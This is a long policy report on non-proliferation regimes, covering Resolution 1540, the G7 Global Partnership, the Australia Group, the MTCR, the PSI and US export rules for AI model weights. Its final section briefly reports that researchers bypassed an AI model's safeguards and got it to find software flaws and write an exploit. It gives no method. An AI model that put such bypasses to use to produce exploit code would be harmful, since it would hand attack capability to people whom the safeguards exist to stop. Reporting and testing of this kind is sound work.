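In 2016, biological and nuclear weapons had the same score on prohibitions. The nuclear score was low partly because only 41 states had banned private actors from having means of delivery for nuclear weapons. Neither the nuclear treaties nor the conventions against terrorism require such a ban, so states that had only copied those treaties into law lacked one. On border and export controls, the biological score was only four points below the nuclear score.

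Most of the gap comes from the duty to account for materials and secure them. In 2016, 179 states had a legal rule on accounting for nuclear material in production, 104 had one for chemicals, and 52 had one for biological materials. Most of the nuclear rules were the states' safeguards agreements with the IAEA. CWC declarations serve a similar purpose for chemicals, but a government that wants an inventory of its pathogens has to design the system itself.

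Ninety-four states had legal rules on the physical protection of nuclear materials, 55 on chemicals and 50 on biological materials. Chemicals' lead over biological materials almost disappears here, since declaring a chemical does not physically protect it. The Committee was also worried about chemical security and said that the measures for it had hardly changed since 2011.

By 2022 the biological and chemical scores had each risen by eight points and the nuclear score by ten, so the gap between the biological and nuclear scores widened from nine points to eleven. The resolution places the same duty on every state for all three types of weapon, but the scores have not evened out. States have made the most progress in keeping track of materials where a treaty and an agency had already set up much of the system for doing so.

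### Matching requests with donors

Since 2008 the Council has also asked the Committee to match states that need help under paragraph 7 with states and organisations that offer it. A state describes what it needs, such as a draft law or radiation detectors for a border post. The Committee posts a summary on its website, if the state agrees, and circulates the request to possible donors.

For years, the Committee's system for getting help to states worked badly. By April 2016, 56 states and two regional organisations had asked for help. The Committee counted 51 positive replies during the five years under review, more than three for each state that made a request in that time, but it admitted that most of them did not address what the state had asked for. About a third pointed to a project already under way or offered help only if somebody else supplied the money. Only eight of the 47 states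 listed as donors had ever answered a request.

Part of the problem was that many requests were too vague for a donor to act on, and few states used the template that the Committee had written for them in 2007. A small foreign ministry with no one who understands export controls will also struggle to specify which ones are missing. The Committee could not simply pay for the work itself. A UN trust fund for the resolution had received $7.6 million by 2016, and most of the spending had gone on meetings and visits. Larger sums for securing materials go through the Global Partnership.

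Direct contact produced better results. In April 2016 the Committee and the African Union held a conference in Addis Ababa where, for the first time, states that had asked for help could meet possible donors. Twelve of the 16 African states with requests attended. The experts also helped several governments write their reports and action plans, which takes little money.

In November 2024 the Committee revised its procedure to pass on requests for help and process replies faster, but it is too early to judge the effect. In June 2025 its list held 33 requests, from 24 states, to be matched with donors. The Committee asked all member states and 39 organisations to update their offers, and by August two states and one organisation had done so. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), from November, reported five new requests that year. It also listed 46 states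 and 20 organisations offering help, and a shortage of listed donors has never been the problem.

### The dispute over the experts

The Committee failed to agree on a programme of work for 2025. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who handles the subject in New York, told UNODA that the draft went through six revisions. The Council was also late in appointing its committee chairs, so for the first months of the year each month's Council president chaired all the committees. Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, became chair of the 1540 Committee on 29 May.

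The quarrel became public at a Council meeting on 6 August 2025, which the United Nations summarised in *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. The American representative accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training courses and conferences, especially those that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens and chemical weapons investigations. He said Russia had also recently objected to an expert attending a forum on national implementation of the BWC. He blamed China for the missing programme, saying it had blocked consensus by spreading a false story about how export controls hurt trade. China's representative took the floor again to reject the charge.

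Russia's representative argued that Resolution 1540 places heavy duties on national authorities and that nobody should use it as a pretext for interfering in a country's internal affairs. He considered it unacceptable to give the Committee "control and oversight" or to bring in subjects such as counter-terrorism, sanctions and information security. In November Russia again opposed what it saw as attempts to stretch the experts' activities beyond their mandate, and the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from regional meetings. The underlying disagreement, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing note by the independent organisation Security Council Report, is that the United States wants less Committee oversight of the experts, while Russia wants them under the Committee's strict direction.

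Russia has a point about the mandate, which is to report on how states carry out the resolution. But attending a forum on carrying out the BWC does not seem to give the experts control over anybody, since paragraph 8 of the resolution already encourages states to carry out the convention. Britain's representative called the objections to the experts' attendance unwarranted. Neither the American nor the British account is neutral, however, and the Committee does not publish the reasons members give for objecting.

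China's complaint is older, and other countries share it. China's representative called for export controls to be fair and non-discriminatory and for an end to restrictions on peaceful uses in developing countries. Pakistan's representative warned that the supplier groups must avoid becoming cartels and proposed a UN working group on access to technology. India had raised much the same concern in 2004.

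The failure did less damage than one might expect. Without a programme, the Committee still took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, down from 32 the year before. It also approved its first voluntary technical guide, on export controls, and ran a training course in Panama for Latin American and Caribbean contact points. The longer decline is more serious, since the Committee and its experts took part in 88 outreach events in 2013.

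The Committee approved its 2026 programme after minor changes to a single draft. It again had no chair at the start of the year, and Britain, its vice-chair since 2011 and Council president in February, ran the process. Navalta credited her team's familiarity with each member's position and a text that balanced members' priorities while "deliberately avoiding areas that could have led to disagreement". The programme concentrates on technical help, drawing more states into the Committee's work and timing events so more can attend. Members reached agreement by leaving out the dispute over the experts, which remains unresolved.

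The Committee also had unfilled posts in March 2026. Its Group of Experts had six members out of nine, and the Committee was still considering the three vacancies. The group's new coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria, is a Brazilian engineer who has worked as a nuclear inspector for the IAEA. The Committee still had no chair that month, so the United States, as Council president, gave its annual briefing. At the end of April, Bahrain's ambassador, then Council president, sent the closing remarks to the Costa Rica workshop, which suggests that the Committee still had no chair.

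These gaps matter more now because the 2027 review is approaching. The Committee asked states to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May 2026, and on 29 June the experts briefed the director of UNODA on the preparations. UN staff cuts have also slowed translation. Routine work continued in July, when the Gambian defence ministry and UNODA opened a two-day workshop for officials from different agencies, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026).

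### A committee that cannot inspect or punish

A state can ignore the Committee without penalty. Eight states have never submitted a report, and the Committee has responded only by sending more letters. It visits a state only when invited. If it found a serious breach, it could only tell the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any penalty.

The usual reply is that the Committee's task was to help states write their own laws, and that inspection would have been the wrong tool. This is largely convincing for paragraph 2 of the resolution. Criminal laws are public, so an expert in New York can check them without visiting the country, and punishing a government that lacks trained lawyers would not have produced a better statute. Between 2008 and 2016, the number of states with a law against financing nuclear weapons for private actors rose from 66 to 158, and the number with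 at least one enforcement measure against private chemical weapons activity rose from 96 to 161. Some of these laws would have been passed anyway, but for many states the Committee was one of the few bodies asking about them.

The reply is weaker for paragraph 3, which requires states to control physical items. Prohibitions rose by 15 points between 2011 and 2016, while accounting, security, border and export controls, which cost more than passing a statute, rose by about five. Legal texts are also the weakest evidence of practice for these controls. An inspector visiting a pathogen store would learn a good deal that no matrix could show. But states without an inventory system mostly need money and trained staff, which a visit would not provide.

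The Committee's record is hardest to defend on paragraph 1, which forbids governments to help private actors. The Committee counts the states that have explicitly committed not to give such help, and there were 139 in 2016. But a government secretly supplying a network like Khan's could make the same commitment, and the Committee would have no way of finding out.

The Security Council might have been able to give the Committee stronger powers in 2004, but probably not by a unanimous vote. Russia still holds that oversight is not a function of the Committee, which only collects and publishes information. The closest states have come to accepting inspection is voluntary peer review, in which governments examine each other's controls and compare practice. The Committee registered two new peer reviews between March 2024 and August 2025.

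## The G7 Global Partnership and its projects

Much of the aid money that the 1540 Committee lacks comes from a separate group of donors, the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The Group of Eight (the G7 countries and Russia) founded it at a summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2002, two years before Resolution 1540. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaders worried that terrorists might steal or buy leftover Soviet weapons and materials.

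### The 2002 pledge and the first projects in Russia

The leaders pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years. The United States promised half, so diplomats called the formula "10 plus 10 over 10". It was a political promise without a treaty, so nobody could force a government to pay its share.

The leaders also adopted six principles, parts of which reappeared almost word for word in Resolution 1540. One called for "appropriate effective measures" to account for and secure dangerous items in production, use, storage and transport, which is nearly identical to paragraph 3(a) of the resolution. Others dealt with physical protection, border controls and export controls. At Kananaskis a few rich governments set these standards for themselves and invited others to follow. Two years later the Security Council made them mandatory for all states. The word "appropriate" is vague, which did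 little harm in a summit statement but caused a lot of trouble later.

Under separate guidelines for the projects, recipients were to exempt the aid from taxes, protect donors from lawsuits and let donors' representatives visit the sites to check the work. Donors could therefore ask for access as a condition of paying, whereas the 1540 Committee can visit only if invited.

Russia was the main recipient at first. According to the Arms Control Association's *G7 Global Partnership*, the first priorities carried over from the threat-reduction programmes that began after the Soviet Union fell. There were four:

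- Chemical weapons. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes, the largest stockpile in the world, and donors helped to build and equip plants to destroy it.
- Nuclear submarines. The Soviet navy left behind a large fleet of retired submarines, many of them still afloat with fuel in their reactors. Donors paid to remove the fuel and cut up the hulls.
- Fissile material, meaning the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb. The aim was to turn surplus stocks into forms that would be hard to use in weapons.
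- Weapons scientists. Donors paid former weapons researchers to do civilian work, partly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, so that they had less reason to sell their skills abroad.

In its own summary, the Global Partnership overstates what it achieved in its first decade. It claims measurable results in all four areas, including the destruction of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in 5.6 million munitions. That figure is the whole Russian stockpile, which Russia did not finish destroying until September 2017, and Russia paid most of the cost itself. Under the biggest plan for fissile material, the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium each, but the plan stalled and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. The chemical work still has an unusually solid record, because OPCW inspectors checked the destruction and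 could count what was gone.

### Expansion and the break with Russia

In 2008 the Partnership expanded its work worldwide, and in 2011 the leaders agreed to continue it beyond the original ten years. According to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, biosecurity moved up the agenda from 2014. Since 2021 members have also worked on biological risks in Africa, disinformation about WMD, reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, and helping Ukraine counter WMD threats.

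The Partnership had done most of its early work in Russia, which the other members expelled in 2014 after it invaded Crimea. The ISTC later moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended more of the old cooperation. Canada had been supporting a project to send uranium from Kazakhstan to Russia for disposal, but the material was secured in Kazakhstan instead, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025). Ukraine received 12 per cent of that programme's spending over the six years, more than any other country.

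The Partnership now has 31 members. Most are European countries or other close partners of the G7, though Kazakhstan, Mexico and the Philippines also belong. China has never joined.

### How a proposal finds a donor

The Partnership has no founding treaty, common fund or permanent secretariat. The country that chairs the G7 also chairs the Partnership that year and sets its priorities. Italy held the presidency in 2024 and Canada in 2025. France holds it in 2026, and the United States is due to follow in 2027.

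Members and the organisations that carry out projects meet twice a year as a working group. They met in Paris from 11 to 13 February 2026. UN bodies attended, and the next meeting is due in November, according to ISTC (2026). Between meetings, experts work in four sub-groups. Three deal with nuclear and radiological, chemical, and biological security. The fourth, which British and French defence officials co-chair, handles problems common to all three. Members also share sensitive information through a secure website closed to outsiders, according to the Global Partnership.

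Usually, an organisation such as the IAEA, Interpol or a research institute proposes a project it wants to carry out, through what members call the matchmaking process. Donors look through the proposals, and a government that likes one negotiates with the applicant and pays it directly. At the end of the year, members report their projects for a joint list, the Programming Annex.

An evaluation by Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, describes its Weapons Threat Reduction Program as the Partnership's informal secretariat, which manages the matchmaking, maintains the website and writes communications. The arrangement is inexpensive but fragile. Partners told the evaluators they were worried because key long-serving officials were due to retire within a few years.

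Applicants also complained that, although the matchmaking was good in theory, the money came from a few members, especially Canada, the United States and Britain. Some organisations had stopped submitting proposals because they did not expect to reach any new donor. Vague requests are less of a problem here than at the 1540 Committee, because research institutes that depend on grants know how to write proposals.

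### What members report spending

The Global Partnership's *GP Annex* gives these totals:

| Year | Projects | Reported value (US$) | Members reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 295 | about 1.1 billion | 18 |
| 2019 | 182 | 534 million | not stated |
| 2020 | 245 | 669 million | 14 |
| 2021 | 181 | 477 million | 10 |
| 2022 | 282 | 2.1 billion | 17 |
| 2023 | 319 | 2.0 billion | 25 |
| 2024 | 424 | 1.92 billion | 18 |
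| 2025 | 344 | 3.13 billion | 15 |

These sums are far larger than the UN trust fund for Resolution 1540. But members count their own projects, and the number of members that report changes from year to year, so the totals are a poor guide to trends. The numbers of reporting members and reported projects both fell from 2024 to 2025, yet the total value rose by more than 60 per cent, which a few very large projects could explain.

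The balance between weapon types also shifts from year to year. Of the 424 projects in 2024, 153 were on biosecurity. In 2025 nearly half were nuclear or radiological, more than 100 were biological and 56 were chemical, according to *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026). The chemical work included helping the OPCW identify undeclared chemical weapons in Syria. The projects covered 158 countries, but a country may well be counted for sending a few officials to a regional course.

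### Three projects and their results

Canada's programme offers the clearest view of individual projects. Goss Gilroy, a consulting firm, evaluated it for Global Affairs Canada in a report published in March 2025. The firm interviewed more than 100 people and studied a sample of about ten projects in each main field. Over six years, Canada spent C$186 million on nuclear and radiological security, C$237 million on biological security and C$57 million on chemical security.

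The nuclear example is the port of Beirut, which an explosion wrecked in August 2020. Canada helped restore the port's radiation detectors by funding the US Department of Energy, which received C$42 million from Canada over the six years for this and other nuclear security projects. The evaluators concluded that Lebanese customs officers could again look for smuggled nuclear and radioactive material and remove it from ordinary trade. They did not report the number of seizures. A low number would be hard to interpret, because the detectors might be deterring smugglers or there might be no smuggling.

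The chemical example is a searchable database for customs officers. One chemical can be shipped under many names, and an officer without a chemistry degree has little chance of recognising a nerve agent ingredient on an invoice. Canada gave the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, C$3 million for chemical security projects, including this database, which links controlled chemicals to molecular identifiers so that non-specialists can look them up. Its three phases were a prototype, field tests and a web version. The evaluators found that customs and border staff were using such databases to identify hazardous chemicals. This is better evidence than a count of people trained, though it does not show that anyone caught an illegal shipment.

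As one of its 114 biological projects, Canada supported training and supplies for three laboratories in Ghana that were meant to test for animal diseases. When COVID-19 overwhelmed the only laboratory in the country that tested for it, the three were able to take on some of the work. The project proved useful in a real emergency, but that emergency was a natural outbreak, and a laboratory that can diagnose a disease quickly may still be unable to prevent the theft of samples.

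Canada's spending shows the same overlap between biosecurity and public health. Of the C$237 million for biological security, C$110 million went, mostly because of COVID-19, to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine development. Vaccines reduce the damage a biological attack could do, but this money did not pay for locked freezers and inventories, where the 1540 Committee found the largest gap.

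The evaluators acknowledged that they had consulted the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects, and that most projects with proper performance measures were too new to show final results. They thought it reasonable to expect that the programme had reduced threats, but could not measure by how much. It is difficult to prove that a training course prevented an attack. Destroying chemical weapons in Russia was expensive and slow, but progress could be measured by the tonnes destroyed.

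Chatham House, a London research institute, carried out the first independent evaluation of the Partnership as a whole, which appeared in February 2026. It reviewed 13 projects or groups of projects and judged the Partnership's role decisive in reducing the risks it was set up to address. The Canadian programme and Britain's biological security programme, two of the most active donors, paid for the evaluation, which is a reason for some caution about the praise but makes the criticism more persuasive. According to the Global Partnership's summary, the evaluators found uneven engagement, even in attendance at meetings, and a dangerous reliance on a few donors and individual champions. They also found that members no longer shared one dominant problem, as they had when they were dealing with Russia's leftover arsenal. Members have promised to respond to each of the 17 recommendations.

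### First steps on AI

Canada made new technologies one of its themes for 2025. *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Canada wanted a strategy for concerns that cut across all weapon types, including technology, disinformation and trade controls. From 2 to 4 June, it held a workshop at Wilton Park, a British conference centre, where weapons specialists, technology companies and academics discussed AI, synthetic biology, quantum technologies and 3D printing.

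Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) describes earlier efforts as scattered and opportunistic. Some members had funded useful tools, such as an Interpol system that uses machine learning to give early warning of biological threats, but nobody had coordinated them. The report also says that leading AI companies build safeguards into their models, while smaller start-ups may not know what to guard against. It warns against hackathons, open contests in which programmers search for flaws. These may work well in ordinary cybersecurity, but a public search for ways to make a pathogen with a model could spread dangerous knowledge.

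The workshop mostly recommended organisational measures. The Partnership should map the relevant companies and institutes, scan regularly for new developments, run exercises based on invented scenarios and agree on a common way of assessing risk. It could also send open letters to the weapons treaty bodies raising questions about new technology, and set problems for industry to solve, as NATO does in one of its innovation programmes. A longer list of possibilities includes "evaluating, training and monitoring AI models" so that their use in this field is safe. The report is the rapporteur's personal account of the discussion, and it describes the recommendations as meant for the participants, with no standing as policy.

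Members adopted a narrower programme. In November 2025 they agreed on joint aims for the cross-weapon sub-group, one of which, according to the Global Partnership's *CBRN Security*, is to address the benefits and risks of technologies relevant to WMD. Under this aim they set up an 18-month pilot, IMPACT WMD, which was to begin in spring 2026 and so should end in late 2027. The Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD* sets out three strands of work, in which members and technologists will develop a shared vocabulary, use scanning and scenarios to look for the most important risks and opportunities, and hold short "sprints" to design pilot projects. The scanning and scenarios came out of the workshop, but the three strands do not include the common risk framework or the open letters.

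The web page for IMPACT WMD mentions no budget, so the pilot counts as adopted but not clearly funded. An earlier pilot suggests that a single member might provide the money. At a meeting in Nagasaki in November 2023, members decided by consensus to counter disinformation about WMD. Canada then financed an 18-month pilot, as the Global Partnership's *Countering WMD Disinformation* records. In January 2026 Canada began a second phase worth C$5 million, which runs to March 2028, according to the Government of Canada's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction-related Disinformation*.

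Canada may do the same for AI. It used to have a separate budget line for helping states carry out Resolution 1540, but by 2022 this had shrunk to less than C$1 million a year. In 2024 Canada redirected the budget line to problems common to all weapon types, including new technologies and disinformation. It did so partly because it now saw more of the danger coming from states, whereas the resolution is mainly about non-state actors. At least in Canada's programme, work on AI is partly replacing work on Resolution 1540.

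France's priorities for 2026 give technology less prominence. The welcome statement (Global Partnership, 2026) lists three objectives: to strengthen the group's governance, bring in new countries and organisations, and make its work better known. It describes technology as changing the risks. France also promised to carry out the priorities members had updated under Canada, so the pilot can go ahead without being one of France's own themes.

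At the Partnership's working group meeting in Vancouver in November 2025, the 1540 Support Unit of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) proposed an AI tool to help national authorities with export controls. It would identify controlled goods and flag possible cases of proliferation. A small licensing office might, for example, enter the description of a pump and learn which control list it could be on. A trained official would still have to check the answer, because an error could let a sensitive item through. In June 2026 UNODA was still looking for partners and funding, and there was no sign that a Partnership member had agreed to pay for the tool.

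Nearly all of this work treats AI as a new tool for people who already fight proliferation, or as a trend to watch. The pilot and the joint aims place no duty on AI developers, and the Global Partnership, which works by funding projects, has no obvious way to create one.

### Why the club works, and whom it leaves out

The Partnership's main advantage over the 1540 Committee is that it can act without the agreement of governments that oppose its work. In 2025, while the Committee was deadlocked over its programme, the Partnership's members adopted new aims for biological work and for work covering several types of weapon, along with a revised vision for chemical security. They could also help Ukraine against Russian chemical attacks, which Russia would almost certainly not have allowed the Committee to do.

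Members can also move money quickly. Canada's programme reserves some funds each year for emergencies. In 2020–21 it received an extra C$102.5 million, mostly for the pandemic, and spent nearly all of it within the year. The informal structure helps because a donor and an applicant can sign a contract without waiting for 30 other governments to agree.

However, the Partnership can only work where it is welcome. It can still help a customs service in Africa or a laboratory in Southeast Asia, but it no longer has access to Russia, which holds the world's largest nuclear arsenal. It also has no influence over how China controls its own materials. China's absence from a similar partnership on AI would matter even more, since Chinese companies are among the leading developers. Chatham House warned that many people see the Partnership as a Western body, and this may make some governments reluctant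 to accept its help or its standards. France's plan to recruit new members might make the Partnership seem less Western, but it would not bring in Russia, and inviting China would risk introducing the disputes that have slowed the 1540 Committee.

The other weakness is that funding is voluntary, and in 2021 only ten members reported any projects. The money is also very concentrated. Canada is one of the leading donors, yet its core budget of C$73.4 million a year equals less than 2 per cent of the value that members reported for 2025. Much larger donors must account for the rest, and the United States has been the largest since it promised half of the original pledge. If the United States lost interest, the other members could probably keep meeting, but they would struggle to replace its money. The United States will also choose the priorities for 2027, when the AI pilot is due to end.

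## The Australia Group, the missile regime and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The Global Partnership pays to secure dangerous materials where they are kept. Three other informal arrangements deal with attempts to buy or ship them. The Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are supplier groups whose members agree on which goods need an export licence. Under the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), governments promise to stop suspect shipments in transit. None of the three rests on a treaty. Resolution 1540 later required every state to have export controls, but many governments still take their control lists from supplier groups like these.

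### A valve on the Australia Group's list

In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade, partly from Western firms. Several governments responded with export controls, but the controls differed, so a buyer who failed in one country could try another. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise them, and what became the Australia Group first met in Brussels in June 1985. The group later extended its controls to biological goods. It now has 43 participants (42 countries and the European Union), meets once a year and works by consensus, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*.

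The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation divides the Australia Group's lists into five parts: ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment parts also cover related technology and software. The lists go further than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. For example, sodium fluoride, which is used in toothpaste but can also help to make sarin, is on the Australia Group's lists but not the Convention's.

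One entry on the Australia Group's control list covers valves for chemical plants. Making sarin involves highly corrosive chemicals, so a producer wants valves lined with a resistant material such as a nickel alloy or a fluoropolymer. Drug and pesticide factories buy the same valves. The group recommended changes to this entry in November 2013, but its recommendations have no legal force. American exporters had to follow the new wording only after the US Commerce Department added it to the national control list in June 2015 (Federal Register, *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions*, 2015). Britain's list marks entries from the Australia Group with an A and those from the missile regime with an M (UK government, 2025).

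Suppose a trading company abroad orders 200 of these valves from a British manufacturer. The manufacturer must apply for a licence, because the Australia Group guidelines apply to each transfer of a listed item. Officials check whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer is genuine and what record the destination country has. If the buyer cannot name a factory that needs 200 valves, officials will probably refuse the licence. They then inform the other members, and any member that receives the same order should consult Britain before approving it. This "no undercut" rule makes it harder for the buyer to get the valves from another member. It does not apply to sales from China, which has its own export controls but is not a member.

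Governments approve most applications for export licences. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Australia Group* (2011), they deny an export only when they are particularly concerned that the goods may end up in weapons. Each government makes that judgement alone and can get it wrong. In January 2012, when Syria was already in civil conflict, Britain licensed the sale of two chemicals on the group's list, sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride, to a Syrian company, supposedly for finishing aluminium. Britain revoked the licences that July, after the EU had tightened its sanctions and before anything had shipped.

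### The missile regime's presumption of refusal

The Missile Technology Control Regime applies the same method to delivery systems. Seven states announced it on 16 April 1987, according to NTI, and it now has 35 members. It first covered missiles able to carry a nuclear warhead, defined as those that can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. In the early 1990s members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

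The regime's list has two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and drones above the threshold and their main subsystems. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption" that governments will refuse to export these items, whatever the purpose, and rule out the export of factories for making them. Category II contains less sensitive parts and materials, whose export governments consider case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* lists six factors for governments to weigh, including the recipient's missile and space programmes, the likely end use and the risk that terrorists might obtain the goods.

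Each government still decides for itself how to apply the presumption, and the United States has loosened its own reading. Large surveillance and strike drones fall into Category I because they can carry heavy loads a long way. Washington tried to persuade the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, then adopted a new national reading in July 2020, which the official responsible explains in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020). The State Department modified its guidance again on 15 September 2025. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, this still did not go far enough, because missiles and drones are now widely available and selling American ones to chosen partners helps US security. That is a serious argument for arming allies, but if every exporter applies it to its own allies, little remains of the presumption.

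### Stopping ships under the Initiative

Licensing fails when a seller lies or never applies. President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, less than six months after the United States had released the *So San* and its cargo of North Korean missiles. That September, eleven countries agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles. It is a political commitment with four main parts:

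- Participants stop shipments of WMD, delivery systems and related materials to or from states and private actors "of proliferation concern", alone or together.
- They share intelligence about such shipments quickly.
- They strengthen their own laws where these are too weak to allow a seizure.
- They take particular steps as far as national and international law allow. These include searching suspect ships that fly their own flag or enter their ports, seriously considering requests from others to board their ships, and denying suspect aircraft passage through their airspace.

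The last commitment is cautious because the law of the sea restricts the boarding of foreign ships. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board without that country's consent only on a few grounds, such as piracy, slave trading or the lack of any nationality. Carrying missile parts is not one of them. The United States partly got around this restriction by signing boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Liberia and Panama, where much of the world's merchant fleet is registered. Under the Liberian agreement, the US Navy may board if Liberia has not answered a request within two hours. Even when boarding is allowed, keeping the cargo still requires a law that forbids the shipment.

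The best-known case is that of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship registered in Antigua and Barbuda, whose diversion in October 2003 brought down the Khan network. American and British intelligence had been following its cargo of centrifuge parts for Libya. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, the United States asked Germany for help. The German government asked the owner, who ordered the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, so nobody needed to board it at sea. Officials in Taranto removed five containers. Two months later Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes.

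Senior members of the Bush administration, including Condoleezza Rice and John Bolton, presented the seizure as a success for the Initiative. John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, later said that it had been a separate operation. The timing supports his account, since the intelligence work on Khan had begun years earlier and Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, before Bush announced the Initiative. All four governments were founding participants and did roughly what the principles describe, but they were also close allies and would very probably have cooperated anyway. The operation also missed a container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya. Libya reported it in 2004.

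Other claims are harder to check. In May 2005 Rice spoke of eleven successful efforts in nine months but gave few details. The secrecy is understandable, because publishing a case could expose an informant, but it leaves outsiders to judge the Initiative mostly by its exercises and the boarding agreements.

### Consensus with Russia and without it

The three arrangements differ in membership and in how they decide.

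| | Australia Group | Missile regime | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1985 | 1987 | 2003 |
| Participants | 42 countries and the EU | 35 countries | more than 100 countries |
| Russia | outside | member | endorsed the principles in 2004 |
| China | outside | outside | outside |
| India | member | member | outside |
| Decisions | consensus | consensus | each state for itself |

Two members of the missile regime, Russia and Ukraine, have been at war since February 2022. Because decisions need consensus, either can block a change to the list. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the invasion had made consensus even harder to reach in a regime whose members already disagreed about its purpose. The American attempt to change the drone rules predates the war, so the invasion cannot explain all of the difficulty in reaching agreement. Members could still agree on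 general language. In a statement for the regime's 35th anniversary, adopted at a plenary in Montreux in 2022, they called the guidelines and list an international benchmark for best practice (MTCR).

In June 2024 the Australia Group's members revised their control lists "in response to emerging threats" and updated the factors they use to decide what belongs on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). All the members belong to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, and most are American allies or close partners, which makes agreement easier. The drawback is that Russia and China, both large chemical producers, take no part in the group's decisions or its exchange of information about refused exports. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes the lists as de facto international standards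 but also reports renewed criticism of the group. Kazakhstan is the only non-member that has formally adhered to the group's guidelines.

Russia's position matters least in the Proliferation Security Initiative, which takes no binding votes. A state that objects to an operation can stay out of it, and the others need only the consent of the flag or port state concerned. The drawback is that participants are never obliged to take any particular action. In 2023, South Korea hosted the initiative's twentieth-anniversary meeting and a naval exercise.

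### An American list of model weights

No supplier group lists the weights of general-purpose AI models. The nearest counterpart was a national rule, the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models.

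The entry for model weights, 4E091, covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Faegre Drinker). The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology. It exempted models with openly published weights, and closed models weaker than the best open one, even above the threshold (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). The exemption was sensible, since a licence cannot keep a file from people who can already download it or something better. But it meant that the rule would control fewer models whenever anyone, including a developer in a country it was meant to restrict, released a stronger open model.

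BIS also wanted companies that stored listed weights abroad to meet strict security conditions. It told cloud companies to treat a request for help training a listed model as a warning sign if the customer had a foreign parent company. These provisions addressed the possibility that someone could acquire weights by renting computers, without importing anything.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Industry and allied governments had objected to the rule, which stayed in the federal code after the announcement. A year later the GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule remained legally in effect. BIS formally removed most of the original rule,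 including the weights listing, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the listing, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Meanwhile, the US government had restricted access to two AI models by letter. Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on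 top AI models*.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery, and the government has not published its own evidence. If the tests were accurate, foreigners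 could get almost everything the order denied them elsewhere.

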